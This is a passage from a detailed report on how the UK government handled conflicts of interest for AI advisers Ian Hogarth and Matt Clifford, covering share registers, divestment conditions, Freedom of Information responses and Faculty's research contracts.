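The scope fits the Institute's main task, because the company with most to lose from a bad test result is usually the one that built the model, and Hogarth had to sell his shares in such companies or give up any gain from them. The results have also become more visible. Kahn, a journalist at *Fortune*, wrote in August 2026 that AI companies frequently publish the Institute's findings in the technical reports they release with their models (Kahn, 2026, *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*). The Institute also has closer ties with some developers. It describes an expanded research partnership with Google DeepMind, and a chair who owned shares in a partner company would have a conflict even if the Institute never tested that company's models.

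The link is less direct for companies that depend on the model builders. Oriole's potential customers, who build AI data centres, will buy less equipment if governments slow the release of new models. A start-up that builds its product on Claude could lose customers if testers found a serious flaw in Claude. These effects are usually weak, since one test result would rarely change a network supplier's value by much. A department that treated every such effect as a conflict of interest would have to bar its chair from most of the technology industry, and Hogarth would probably have had to leave Plural to take an unpaid post.

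A fixed scope is harder to defend when the work changes. The government first presented the Taskforce as a way to help Britain adopt safe AI, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. By November 2023, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, was telling the Lords committee that the new AI Safety Institute would aim "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The emphasis moved again, towards crime and national security, with the change of name Kyle announced on 14 February 2025. A company making AI fraud-detection tools might have looked irrelevant in 2023 but relevant in 2025.

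The government had foreseen this, and promised in June 2023 to check regularly as the work developed. DSIT updated Hogarth's register ten days after Kyle's announcement, but said only that the change reflected his reappointment. The register still listed the conditions under the heading "Chair of the AI Safety Institute", and there was no sign in it that anyone had reviewed his other holdings again in light of the new focus, though the government may have done so in private.

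### Sixteen months without a register

At the parliamentary hearing on 12 September 2023, Baroness Stowell, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, asked Hogarth how he was managing his conflicts of interest. He replied that he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary, had gone through every investment he had made. Stowell thought DSIT should publish the steps taken, partly for his protection. Hogarth welcomed the idea, but gave the commercial side of the sales as a reason to wait "until it is all done".

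Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, was another witness on the panel and told the peers that his company particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment. This was not improper, but DSIT had not yet named Stability AI as one of Hogarth's holdings. If the peers had seen the list, they could have asked both men about it.

Stowell wrote to Munby on 22 September, and Munby replied on 19 October in a letter from DSIT. Munby wrote that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and she would not publish it. Hogarth had been in the role for four months when she wrote that they "are putting in place" mitigations for each holding.

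Munby had a reasonable case for withholding some details while the sales were under way. A buyer who knows that the seller has to sell can hold out for a lower price, and a start-up may not want its shareholders' business discussed in public. But DSIT could have told the public sooner that there was a rule on price, and that Hogarth had to step aside from some decisions at Plural, without naming any company. The case for keeping the names secret also weakened with each sale Hogarth completed.

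Journalists had less success than the peers. At the end of October 2023, Byline Times published *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by the non-profit group The Citizens. The group had asked DSIT whether Paul Christiano, a researcher on the Taskforce's advisory board who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, still had a financial interest in that company, but DSIT did not respond. The article also noted that two founders of DeepMind had invested in Entrepreneur First, the firm co-founded by the board's vice-chair, Matt Clifford. Its tone is hostile and much of it concerns the members' philosophical views, but the question about OpenAI was fair, and the government's promise to divest had covered only Hogarth.

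The peers returned to the subject in February 2024, in the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI*. They had spoken to Munby in private and were reassured by how seriously the government took the matter. They wrote that there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in policy. This is the closest thing to an outside verdict on his conduct, but it rests on conversations with the two people who had made the agreement, not on an audit.

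The peers were more critical of DSIT's openness, because it had set no deadline for confirming that the mitigations were complete and had published too little about the types of mitigation. They could find some of Hogarth's investments on his website and on Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, but those sources did not show what he had since sold. They recommended that, for high-profile AI posts, the government should describe the types of mitigation and confirm publicly, within six months of the appointment, that they were complete. For Hogarth, that period had already ended in December 2023.

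Donelan (2024) sent the government's response with a letter dated 17 April 2024. In the response, the government agreed that it was important to guard against conflicts of interest and explained that everyone joining the Institute's research unit had to declare theirs. It made no commitment on the six-month statement and did not mention the chair's holdings. The correspondence continued into May, according to the list of letters in UK Parliament's *Large language models*.

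DSIT published the registers that autumn, after a change of government. It published Clifford's on 10 October 2024, opened a web page for the department's registers on 14 October, and added Hogarth's on 18 October (DSIT (2024)). Hogarth had less than two months of his first term left. Stowell, who had long been asking for publication, welcomed it in a Lords debate on 21 November and said it set "a really good example to everyone else" (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024)). DSIT had published more about Hogarth than the rules for direct appointments required.

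### How long he stayed

The register also showed when Hogarth's appointment would end. On the day the register appeared, the news service MLex reported that he was due to leave in December and that his departure could disrupt the Institute's work (Krupa and Hersey (2024), in *Appointment of UK AI safety institute's chief due to end in December*). DSIT instead gave him a second term of about two months, from 12 December 2024 to 9 February 2025, and then a third, which ended on 9 December 2025. The short second term looks like a stopgap while ministers decided what to do with the Institute.

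The Institute's website and his own profile still listed him as chair in 2026, which suggests that he carried on after that. But DSIT had added no fourth term to his register by January 2026, and the Institute's website is not reliably up to date. At the end of November 2026 it still listed the Institute as part of DSIT, although the Institute had moved to the Cabinet Office that summer.

Official announcements from later in 2026 do not show whether Hogarth was still chair. When the Cabinet Office appointed Jade Leung as the Institute's vice-chair in September, it did not name the chair. The Institute's letter to the Prime Minister in November came from its two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), but directors run an organisation from day to day, so this does not show that the post of chair was vacant. If Hogarth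 was still in the post after mid-June 2026, he had passed the three-year maximum in the Cabinet Office's current guidance.

Munby told the peers in 2023 that Taskforce appointees would come under the government's business appointment rules when their terms ended. Those rules can restrict the jobs people take after leaving public office, usually for a set period that begins on the day they leave. When the person leaving is a venture investor who has seen AI companies' unreleased models, the public would need to know the exact date.

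## Clifford's review of AI policy in 2024 and the first information requests

Matt Clifford advised the new Labour government in the summer of 2024 on how to grow Britain's AI industry, while holding shares in about forty young companies, many of them in AI. He had declared his interests privately to DSIT. The department published a list of those interests on 10 October, five weeks after his term as reviewer had ended. On the same day, it answered a Freedom of Information Act (FOI) request about him. The requester asked about Faculty, a company that had by then won more than £1.5 million of research work from the government's AI safety body.

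### Six weeks in the summer

Labour won the general election on 4 July 2024. Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, appointed Clifford for a listed term of 22 July to 3 September. The post took four to eight days a month, according to DSIT's list of direct appointments, which gave Clifford a nominal six to eleven working days to review AI policy across government. He may well have worked longer, and he had officials to help him.

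DSIT (2024) announced the review on 26 July and promised that it would consider how much computing power Britain would need by 2030 and how start-ups could access it. DSIT published the terms of reference the same day, under the title *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). Kyle wanted to know how Britain could build a globally competitive AI sector, how the economy and public services could make more use of AI, and what the government should do about data, infrastructure, public purchasing and regulation. Clifford was to interview experts in industry, universities, government and civil society, and report to Kyle.

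The terms dealt with conflicts of interest in one sentence: officials would work with Clifford to "identify and address any potential conflicts of interest that may arise". That wording suits an adviser who might develop a conflict later, but Clifford had potential conflicts from his first day, because he invested in AI companies and Kyle had asked him how to help such companies prosper. However, terms of reference mostly describe the job, and the detailed conditions belong in the letter of appointment.

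Clifford and the government both wanted British AI companies to become more valuable. Their interests could differ over how much public money to spend, which companies should get it, and who else should bear the cost.

The plan appeared on 13 January 2025, more than four months after Clifford's term ended. Its footnotes show that somebody was still consulting sources for it on 15 October and 3 December. Officials may have done this late work without him. If he took part, it is unclear which conditions applied, because DSIT listed no appointment for him on the plan between 3 September and 13 January, when he became the Prime Minister's adviser.

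### Who stood to gain

Clifford made 50 recommendations in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Many, such as those on school skills or the gender balance of the workforce, would affect AI investors slowly, if at all. Five groups of recommendations mattered more to them.

| Recommendations | Who stood to gain most | How widely | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing capacity (1–6) | Chip makers, data-centre builders, and the start-ups and researchers using the machines | A few suppliers, many users | Agree |
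| Access to data (7–13) | Companies training specialised models, for instance in medicine | Depends on the data chosen | Agree, but only partially on 13 |
| Text and data mining (24) | Developers that train models on published work | Most of those training models in Britain | A consultation |
| Government purchasing (33–44) | Start-ups selling AI software to public bodies | Hundreds of possible bidders, fewer winners | Agree |
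| A sovereign AI unit (50) | The companies it backed and their shareholders | A few | Agree |

Clifford wanted the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers, at least twentyfold by 2030. He assumed a pound would buy eight times as much computing by then, which implies spending about two and a half times as much on chips. The suppliers would gain directly. Investors in start-ups could gain too, because a start-up that gets cheap time on a public machine can raise less money and sell fewer new shares, so its existing owners keep more of the business. Clifford's own holdings included San Francisco Compute Company and Hadean Supercomputing, but neither was an obvious supplier for a national supercomputer.

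The data proposals could help a narrower group. Clifford asked the government to find at least five valuable public data sets for AI researchers and companies, and to pay for new ones where start-ups, universities and public bodies needed them. He had shares in LabGenius, which uses AI to design antibody drugs. A new collection of health data might have helped LabGenius, but it might have helped competitors and university laboratories just as much. Any one company's advantage would depend on which data sets ministers picked, and Clifford left that choice to them.

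Text and data mining means copying large amounts of text, images or other material for a computer to analyse, as developers do when they train AI models. Clifford wanted British rules to be "at least as competitive as the EU", where copyright owners can keep some control over such use. The change would mainly have helped companies that train their own models, including large American ones if they trained in Britain. The many start-ups that build products on other companies' models would have gained less. Writers, musicians and publishers feared that they would lose out, and their dispute with the government soon overshadowed much of the plan.

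Clifford's advice on purchasing was the part most closely related to the business of his investment firm, EF. He wanted small pilots with few controls, payments to start-ups for each round of a competition they got through, and tenders designed to attract new suppliers. EF backs very young companies, for which one public contract can persuade other investors that customers exist. But hundreds of start-ups with no link to EF would have had the same opportunity. Faculty might even have lost some work, since it was already an established supplier and would have faced new competitors.

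The last recommendation could help individual companies most. Clifford proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI that would invest in companies directly, start joint ventures and make what DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* calls "concentrated bets" on important areas of research. If an adviser owned 1% of a start-up worth £20 million, and a state fund bought new shares at a price that valued the existing ones at £30 million, his stake would rise on paper from £200,000 to £300,000, even though the company had not sold anything more. Clifford did not choose any companies for the unit, so his conflict of interest was only potential. The people who later chose them would have a greater conflict, and the government brought in investors for that job as well.

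He also suggested that the unit help entrepreneurs start companies and persuade promising founders to move to Britain. This is close to EF's own business, so EF might have gained either a wealthy partner or a publicly funded competitor, and it is hard to tell in advance which.

Two other recommendations concerned bodies in which Clifford had a role but no shares. He advised the government to keep funding the AI Safety Institute, where he was vice-chair of the advisory board. He also suggested ARIA, which he chaired, as one model for the people who would allocate public computing time. People can think well of an organisation they help to run without having a financial motive, though readers could easily find out about both posts.

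### How much his holdings mattered

A reviewer with no shares could have chosen much the same companies and ideas as Clifford. He named several successful companies in the plan, including Google DeepMind and Wayve, a developer of self-driving cars. None of the companies he named was on DSIT's list of his investments. Some of the ideas also predated his review. The government was already creating the National Data Library, for example, and running the AI Safety Institute.

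Clifford's outlook may have influenced the plan more than his shares did. One of his principles was "Be on the side of innovators", meaning that ministers should ask whether each measure helped people trying to do new and ambitious things. After thirteen years of backing founders, he would probably have believed this even if he had sold all his shares. Ministers could have balanced that view by appointing a second reviewer from, say, a trade union or a publisher, but not by placing conditions on his investments.

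Some of the evidence also came from industry. Clifford based his claim that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 on *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a study by the consultancy Public First. He cited "Business leader interviews, August 2024" for the time that AI assistants save. Business leaders know a lot about using AI at work, but some also sell it, and readers cannot tell which interviewees do because they are not named.

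### What the government accepted

Lynch (2025) reported in *AI action plan* that Starmer had promised to take forward all 50 recommendations. The government's detailed reply, published the same day and also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), was a little more cautious. DSIT agreed with 47 recommendations and partially agreed with two, one on a licensed collection of British media for training AI and one on visas for graduates of leading universities. On the remaining one, about text and data mining, it said only that it had launched a consultation.

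DSIT agreed to six recommendations on data but in each case promised only to "explore" how to carry them out. It also agreed to set up the sovereign AI unit, but the ways it said it might help companies did not include direct investment, the part of Clifford's proposal that could most benefit their shareholders. A later progress report, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2026, listed £2 billion committed to computing, five special zones for data centres and up to £500 million for British AI companies through the Sovereign AI Unit.

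The plan had real effects, but Starmer and Kyle decided what to accept from it, and other people took part in the later decisions on the largest sums.

### Faculty and its contracts

In September 2024, before anyone outside government had seen the plan, the FOI request concerned two DSIT advisers' links to Faculty, a company that sold AI research to the department. Clifford and Saul Klein, a venture investor who had sat on DSIT's departmental board, both had a stake in Faculty.

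Faculty had started working for the Taskforce within three months of Hogarth's appointment. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's website for contract notices, lists that first contract at £487,325, and DSIT's own notice, *AI Safety Research Services*, adds "Taskforce Faculty" to the title. Two later notices (Contracts Finder, 2024) record a larger contract in January 2024 and a third that autumn.

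| Period of work | Value | How officials chose Faculty | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September to 3 November 2023 | £487,325 | Direct award | AI safety research |
| 11 January to 11 April 2024 | £1,054,475 | Direct award | Getting round models' safeguards, targeted email fraud, biological data and other topics |
| 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | £298,630 | From a pool of approved suppliers | Threats to the safeguards on advanced models |

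These three contracts total about £1.84 million and are not all of Faculty's government work. Officials awarded the first two without a competition. They justified the first by citing Faculty's "unique capability", which is plausible, since few British companies in 2023 had staff who could test advanced models at short notice. But a direct award leaves no rival bids to compare, so the public relies more on the officials' judgement and on knowing who was advising them.

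Clifford joined the Taskforce's advisory board in September 2023, the month the first contract began. He was still vice-chair when Faculty won the third, six days after DSIT answered the FOI request. Hogarth, the chair, had also owned Faculty shares, but the date he sold them has not been published. The chair and vice-chair of the body buying the research, and a member of the department's board, therefore all had an interest in its supplier at some point. This is at least a perceived conflict. Nothing published suggests that any of the three helped Faculty win work, and an advisory board does not normally choose suppliers.

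Ministers faced similar questions. In March 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle had recused himself from decisions about Faculty. Feryal Clark answered that officials had run the purchase in question without ministers' involvement, and that the contract had begun in February 2024, before Labour took office. Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2025) reproduces the exchange. Her answer covers ministers and one contract, but not what advisers were told or asked about Faculty.

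An adviser who owns shares in AI companies may gain more from a change in policy than from a government contract, although the contract is easier to connect with him. In an invented example, an adviser owns 1% of a supplier and £5 million of shares in other AI companies. The supplier wins a £1 million contract and makes a profit of £200,000, of which his share is £2,000. If investors expect the contract to continue every year and value the supplier at five times its sales, his stake grows by £50,000. If his policy advice raises the value of his other shares by just 2%, he gains £100,000. British policy might move their price by less than that, especially for companies that sell mainly abroad, but stepping aside from purchasing decisions would not remove his larger financial interest in policy.

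### What the requester asked for

DSIT received the request on 12 September 2024. Its *Response* (2024) is dated 10 October, the twentieth working day afterwards and normally the legal deadline for a reply. DSIT had already told the requester that Clifford and Klein "have declared all relevant conflicts of interest" with the Permanent Secretary, and the requester now wanted to see the declarations.

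| What the requester wanted | What DSIT did |
|---|---|
| Clifford's full declarations for the AI Safety Institute and the review | Published a register that day, and withheld the declarations as information available elsewhere |
| Klein's full declaration | Pointed to page 47 of its annual report |
| Clifford's letters to and from the Permanent Secretary, July and August 2024 | Released his appointment letter and related papers, with personal details removed |
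| The same for Klein, March and April 2023 | Replied that it held none |
| The number of potential conflicts in the review, and how officials had dealt with them | Held no total, and referred to the conditions in Clifford's terms of appointment |

DSIT used two exemptions. Section 21 of the Act lets a public body withhold information that the requester can reasonably get in another way. Clifford's register met this test only because DSIT had published it that day, citing "the wider public interest". The exemption is absolute, so officials did not have to weigh the case for secrecy against the case for openness.

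Publishing a register was a sensible way to inform the public, since a page on GOV.UK reaches more people than a letter to one requester. But the requester had asked for full copies of what Clifford wrote, and a published register contains only what the department selects. In January 2025 Democracy for Sale reported that Clifford had told DSIT about some interests missing from the register, and that officials had left out EF's investments because they were commercially sensitive. The Act has a separate exemption for commercial information, which requires officials to weigh the public interest, but DSIT did not cite it in October. It probably should have if Clifford's 2024 declarations already included the missing interests, though he may have declared some of them later.

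The other exemption, section 40(2), protects personal data. DSIT used it to remove junior officials' names, a home address, banking arrangements and the value of an individual's shareholdings. Few would object to the first three. But without values, a reader of the register cannot tell whether Clifford's stake in Faculty was worth £500 or £500,000, and the two would call for quite different conditions. DSIT could have published broad bands, such as "under £10,000" or "over £100,000", and still kept the exact sums private.

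DSIT's admission that it held no count of conflicts is less serious than it sounds, because any total would depend on how officials chose to count. One shareholding can conflict with several recommendations, and one recommendation can affect dozens of shareholdings. A list would have been more useful. Kyle's terms of reference had promised that officials would identify potential conflicts, and an official drafting the section on government purchasing, for instance, would need to know which of Clifford's companies sold to the government.

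The department pointed instead to "comprehensive and robust mitigations" that the Permanent Secretary had agreed. It set these out in section 11 of Clifford's terms of appointment, which it attached as Annex A, but did not describe any of them in the reply itself. By February 2025, DSIT's entry for him in the register listed only the conditions for his next job. DSIT asked him to try to sell his Faculty shares when he became the Prime Minister's adviser in January 2025, and recorded the sale the following month. The 2024 terms had therefore not led him to complete a sale, and he almost certainly owned part of Faculty throughout the review.

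### Saul Klein's entry

Klein joined DSIT's board in April 2023 as one of six or seven interim members from outside government. The board advised on the department's strategy and performance, and its discussions that year included "opportunities in the investment and innovation space". Members had to declare relevant interests at the start of a meeting and take no part in any item where they had a conflict.

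In its annual report for 2023–24, DSIT (2024) listed ten directorships for Klein, including Faculty Science Limited and three companies in the Phoenix Court group, through which he invests. It listed shareholdings for some of his colleagues but none for him. The requester, however, described him as a Faculty shareholder. If he did hold shares, the published entry showed his duty to the company as a director but not his financial stake in it.

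The entry also came late. Klein left the board in August 2024, according to DSIT's *Accountability report* for the following year, and the Permanent Secretary did not sign the annual report listing Klein's interests until 3 September. Anyone who knew to look could have found the Faculty directorship earlier at Companies House, the public register of British companies.

DSIT published more about one of its own officials, Emran Mian, a director general who was married to the chief executive of Unizima. It added a sentence to his entry stating that he would stay out of any discussion or decision about that company or biomanufacturing. It added nothing similar about Klein and Faculty, though the board's general rule would have required Klein to leave a discussion about Faculty. DSIT found no letters between Klein and the Permanent Secretary, but this does not show that Klein failed to declare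 anything. He could have filled in a form for another official, or written outside the two months that the requester chose.

### The department's defence

From the first questions about Faculty to the publication of the plan, DSIT maintained that Clifford had declared his interests to the department and that the Permanent Secretary had agreed conditions to manage them. Clark gave Parliament that answer on 21 January 2025. The same month, a spokesperson told Democracy for Sale that Clifford had declared all relevant outside interests "in full".

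No evidence from the 2024 review contradicts this. It is a good answer to a charge that Clifford hid his investments from the government, and it makes DSIT rather than Clifford responsible for the delay in publishing them, but it does not explain the delay. Officials knew enough about his interests in the summer to agree conditions with him, so they could have published a register in August, while he was still interviewing business leaders and people outside government could still have questioned his advice.

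The defence also depends on the word "relevant", which DSIT interpreted for itself. The public could first test that interpretation using the October register. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* describes a later FOI release that showed interests in almost 500 companies.

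## The conditions on Clifford as the Prime Minister's adviser in 2025

DSIT set fifteen conditions when Clifford became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser on 13 January 2025. He had to try to sell his shares in Faculty. He could keep everything else he owned, including shares in many AI companies, as long as he did not add to his AI holdings or sell them without permission. The conditions were fairly good at stopping him from trading on what he learned in government. They dealt much less well with conflicts of interest in his advice, because he was to advise on the whole AI industry and owned small stakes in much of it.

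### What he owned

The list that DSIT published early in 2025 gives the names of Clifford's investments but not their values.

| How he held them | Number | Some of the names |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 40, including Faculty | Entrepreneur First Operations Limited; Helsing, which makes AI for armed forces; LabGenius; San Francisco Compute Company; Koru Kids, a childcare business |
| Through EF3 Holdings LLP | 4 | Tractable, which uses AI to assess damage to cars; Hadean Supercomputing |
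| As an investor in private funds | 6 | Plural Platform, Chalfen Ventures III, Firedrop and three funds called Tiny |

Some of the forty have little to do with AI policy. Sylvera, for example, rates carbon credits, and Puraffinity makes materials that remove pollutants from water. Entrepreneur First Operations Limited is the most important entry because Clifford owned part of EF, which had stakes in several hundred start-ups that DSIT did not list.

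Clifford also sat on the investment advisory committee of Samos Investments, another venture firm, and was an unpaid director of Accurx, which sells software to the NHS. He had co-founded Code First Girls, which teaches women to code, and was one of its directors and shareholders. He owned shares in Phasecraft, the quantum software company that Hogarth chaired. One of his relatives was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit, and had worked at DSIT on secondment.

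DSIT's list was more informative than the one published by ARIA, the agency Clifford chaired. ARIA collected details of personal shareholdings but did not publish them, so its July 2025 register shows his directorships and public posts but not his shares.

It is unclear exactly when the public could first read the new conditions. Clark told Parliament on 21 January that Clifford's interests and mitigations were on GOV.UK. DSIT dated the text of the new entry 12 February, so MPs who looked there after her answer may have found only the older version.

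### Which companies the limits covered

Most of the limits on investment applied only to companies within what DSIT called "the Scope". A company was in scope if its main business, or a significant portion of it, was any of these:

- developing or deploying AI applications
- training AI models
- developing or deploying AI safety tools
- developing digital skills in the UK
- developing or deploying computing power or digital infrastructure

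This definition had to be much wider than the one DSIT used for Hogarth, because Clifford's plan covered computing, skills and the use of AI across the economy. Code First Girls is a training company, but it probably counted because the definition mentioned digital skills. The definition also covered interests held "through other investment routes", which brought in EF's holdings as well as Clifford's own.

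The word "significant" is hard to interpret, because by 2025 many software companies used AI somewhere in their products. Permutive, which is on Clifford's list, sells advertising technology to publishers, and outsiders cannot easily judge how much of that business is AI. DSIT set no percentage and did not mark which of his companies it considered in scope, so the limits might have covered ten of his direct holdings or thirty.

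### A freeze on buying and selling

Clifford could make no new investments in companies within the Scope during his appointment. He had to stay out of decisions to buy or sell, and he could not change the size of a holding unless the Permanent Secretary agreed in writing.

A freeze of this kind stops an adviser from trading on government plans before they are announced. He cannot buy shares in a drug company when he hears that the government is about to put money into AI drug discovery, or sell shares when he hears of a damaging new rule. The freeze can also shrink his stake in a start-up. When a start-up issues new shares, its investors often have the right to buy enough of them to keep their percentage. If he owns 1% of a company with a million shares and it issues 250,000 more, his stake falls to 0.8% unless the Permanent Secretary lets him buy 2,500 of them.

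Sarah Munby was Permanent Secretary that February, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). If she allowed a sale, she could also stop him from keeping any gain above the value of the shares on the day before his appointment. That date, 12 January, was a good choice because the government published his plan on the 13th, and any rise in value caused by its publication would have counted as a gain.

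However, this control applied only to sales during the appointment. An adviser who waited until he had left could sell at the full price, subject to whatever he and the Permanent Secretary agreed in a final conversation. Waiting was also the easiest option, since Clifford needed permission to sell during the appointment.

DSIT had a separate rule for funds in which he was a passive minority investor. He could add to or sell his stake in such a fund unless his share of any one company in it was worth more than an estimated £2,500. For example, if he had £40,000 in a fund that had put a tenth of its money into one AI start-up, his share of the start-up would be worth £4,000, so he could not add to his stake in the fund or sell it. The £2,500 limit did not affect what he had to declare, and it did not require him to sell anything.

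The rule is poorly drafted. It covers funds that "have investments in portfolio companies", which is true of every venture fund. DSIT presumably meant companies within the Scope. Venture funds also tend to collect their investors' money in instalments over several years, and DSIT did not specify whether paying an instalment Clifford had already promised would count as changing his stake.

### The sale of Faculty

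Faculty was the only company whose shares Clifford had to try to sell. He agreed to use "reasonable endeavours" to sell them as soon as reasonably possible, so failing to find a buyer would not in itself have broken the agreement. If he had not sold them within six months, he and DSIT would have decided together what to do next.

Clifford could sell the shares for no more than their price when he signed the agreement. That price could be the company's latest valuation. If there had been no valuation in the previous 12 months, he and Faculty could work out a figure, which he then had to discuss with DSIT. He could have accepted less if the shares had fallen, whereas the rule that DSIT published for Hogarth appeared to fix the price whichever way the market moved.

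The sale took six weeks at most. On 24 February 2025 DSIT recorded that Clifford had sold his shares, but it did not publish the price or name the buyer.

Clifford may have given up a lot of money. The consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms, but BusinessCloud (2026) reported that the deal was worth more than $1 billion. At that price, even a 0.1% stake would have been worth about $1 million.

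DSIT did not explain why it chose Faculty. It probably did so because Faculty had won contracts from the institute whose advisory board Clifford helped to lead, and people outside government were already asking about it. But he was also about to advise on how Britain should obtain more computing power, and he kept his shares in San Francisco Compute Company.

The department made the sales sound more extensive than they were. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* quotes a DSIT spokesperson describing the arrangements as including "the ongoing divestment of financial interests in scope of his duties". The sale of Clifford's Faculty shares is the only one that the published conditions required and the only one marked on the February list. He may have sold other shares with the Permanent Secretary's consent, but the statement could easily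 have led readers to expect him to sell most of his AI investments.

There is a reasonable case for letting him keep his other holdings. The job was unpaid, took one day a week and was due to last a year. Selling dozens of small stakes in private companies could have taken most of that year, and selling his part of EF would have meant giving up the firm he had co-founded. Few venture investors would accept the job on those terms. Letting him keep the holdings made the post acceptable to him, but it left him with a large financial interest in the AI industry while he advised on it.

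### Entrepreneur First and the ten weeks after leaving

EF needed extra rules because it continually backs new companies. From the start of his appointment until ten weeks after it ended, Clifford had to stay out of EF's investment decisions. He could not give EF investment advice or advise the companies within the Scope that EF had already backed. He also agreed that EF would not invest in any company within the Scope that he had advised or coached since his appointment began.

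This last promise is unusual because it limited EF, although the agreement was between Clifford and DSIT. It also affected EF's core business of coaching founders and then investing in them. If Clifford coached someone with an idea for an AI company, EF would have to turn that company down. He also could not share confidential government information with anyone he coached.

Clifford could not buy shares in a new AI company himself, but EF could still invest in other AI start-ups as long as he had no part in choosing them. He would then own part of those stakes through EF. DSIT could hardly have prevented this without stopping much of EF's business for a year.

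The Permanent Secretary could release him in writing from the limits on EF if she confirmed that he knew nothing confidential and commercially valuable about government policy for "the sub-sector in which the investment is to be made". If EF wanted his opinion of a start-up making AI for architects, she might well have agreed, since the government probably had few confidential plans affecting architects. A start-up that rented out computing power would have been much harder to approve. She would have needed to know what he had heard in Downing Street, as well as in her own department, to decide either case properly.

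The conditions contained no similar clause for Samos Investments. The general ban on investment decisions applied to Clifford's own financial interests, so it would have barred him from Samos's decisions about AI companies only if he stood to gain from them. His duty of confidentiality still applied.

Clifford left the post at the end of July 2025, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025), so the ten weeks ended around 9 October. He stayed on as chair of EF, as he had announced in a LinkedIn post covered by Research Live's *Government's AI adviser to depart for personal reasons*.

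The list that Murray gave Parliament that December still included Clifford, which suggested that he left at a later date. It also gave the start of his term as January 2024, a year too early. If the appointment had run until January 2026, his investments would have stayed frozen until then and the limits on EF would have lasted until late March. He most likely left in July and nobody updated the list, but the department needed the right date to enforce a limit that began on the day he left.

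Ten weeks is also short compared with the time it takes to make policy. If a ten-week limit had applied after Clifford's review in 2024, it would have expired two months before other investors could read his plan.

The final conversation with the Permanent Secretary was meant to cover information that would stay secret for longer. Clifford had to discuss whether he had any "material non-public information", meaning facts that would matter to an investor and are not yet public, and how it might affect his future investments. They could have agreed on a longer ban or on nothing. The conditions did not require either of them to publish the result.

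### Who could check, and what the penalty was

Under this agreement, Munby received Clifford's declarations, approved new jobs and sales, decided on gains, and could release him from the limits on EF. She also had a department to run. The only other officials named in the conditions are the Partnerships Team, whom he had to contact if his interests changed.

The published conditions gave nobody the right to inspect his share records or EF's, and did not require officials to check whether he kept his promises. The National Audit Office had found that this was normal in Whitehall. Outsiders could check a little at Companies House, because British companies report changes in their shareholders at least once a year. But several of the companies on his list were American, and private American companies generally publish nothing similar. There was also no public record of the meetings he left.

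Parts of the agreement depended on Clifford's own judgement. DSIT did not expect his posts at ARIA and the AI Safety Institute to conflict with his new job, and asked him to tell the Permanent Secretary if he thought they did. Yet he was to advise on Britain's sovereign AI capability while chairing ARIA, which funds research on AI hardware and could compete for some of the same money. An official would have been better placed than Clifford to decide whether these roles conflicted.

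Clifford consented to the release of information on his potential conflicts under the Freedom of Information Act. In October 2024, DSIT had withheld the value of an individual's shareholdings because it considered releasing personal data unfair. That argument is harder to make about someone who has agreed to disclosure in advance, although DSIT could still have argued that people did not need exact sums to understand his conflicts.

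None of the fifteen conditions includes a penalty for breaking it, though the longer letter they come from may have contained one. Under the Cabinet Office's code for board members, departments should treat any breach of the code as a breach of the terms of appointment, so dismissal was the obvious penalty. The Cabinet Office's model letter of June 2026, which came too late to apply to Clifford, also includes a duty to cooperate with any investigation into a complaint.

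Once Clifford had left the role, DSIT could no longer dismiss him for breaking the conditions. For the ten weeks after July, it would have had to rely on his word, or on the courts if he had misused confidential information, although he could still have lost his public post at ARIA. Nothing published suggests that he broke any of the conditions.

### When a start-up bids for a contract

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a start-up that makes AI software for booking hospital appointments bids for a public contract. EF owns 10% of the start-up and the adviser owns 20% of EF, so he indirectly owns 2% of the start-up. If winning the contract adds £5 million to the start-up's value, he gains £100,000 on paper.

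Clifford had an interest of this kind in Accurx. Democracy for Sale reported that EF held about 12% of the company on behalf of Clifford and other investors, and that Accurx had earned at least £27 million from the NHS in four years. Clifford stressed that he had never been involved in any health policy that touched on Accurx's work.

In the invented case, the adviser's conditions work well once the contest has begun. He cannot take part in choosing the supplier, because Clifford had to step aside from any public sector procurement decision. He also cannot help the start-up with its bid, tell it what he has heard about the budget, or buy more of its shares before the result.

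Public bodies also have duties under the Procurement Act 2023, which came into force on 24 February 2025, the same day that DSIT recorded the Faculty sale. According to the UK government's *Guidance on Conflicts of Interest* (2024), a public body must look for conflicts among everyone who could influence its decision, which can include outside experts. Indirect interests count, so a stake held through EF would too. Before advertising a contract large enough to come under the Act, officials must record any conflicts. If a conflict gives one bidder an unfair advantage that officials cannot remove, they must exclude that bidder. A start-up could therefore lose its chance of a contract because of its investor's public job, even if the investor had behaved properly.

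Officials can do this only if they know about the stake. In the guidance, the UK government suggests that they check public registers, but Clifford's entry would have listed EF but not most of the companies it had backed. A hospital's purchasing team would have had to ask him, EF or DSIT whether EF owned part of a bidder.

The conditions are less useful before bidding begins. Months earlier, someone has to decide whether hospitals should buy this kind of software at all, and whether companies with few previous customers may bid. An adviser can influence those decisions without taking part in anything officials would call procurement. For a young company, these early decisions may matter more than how officials score the bids.

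### When a policy helps every start-up

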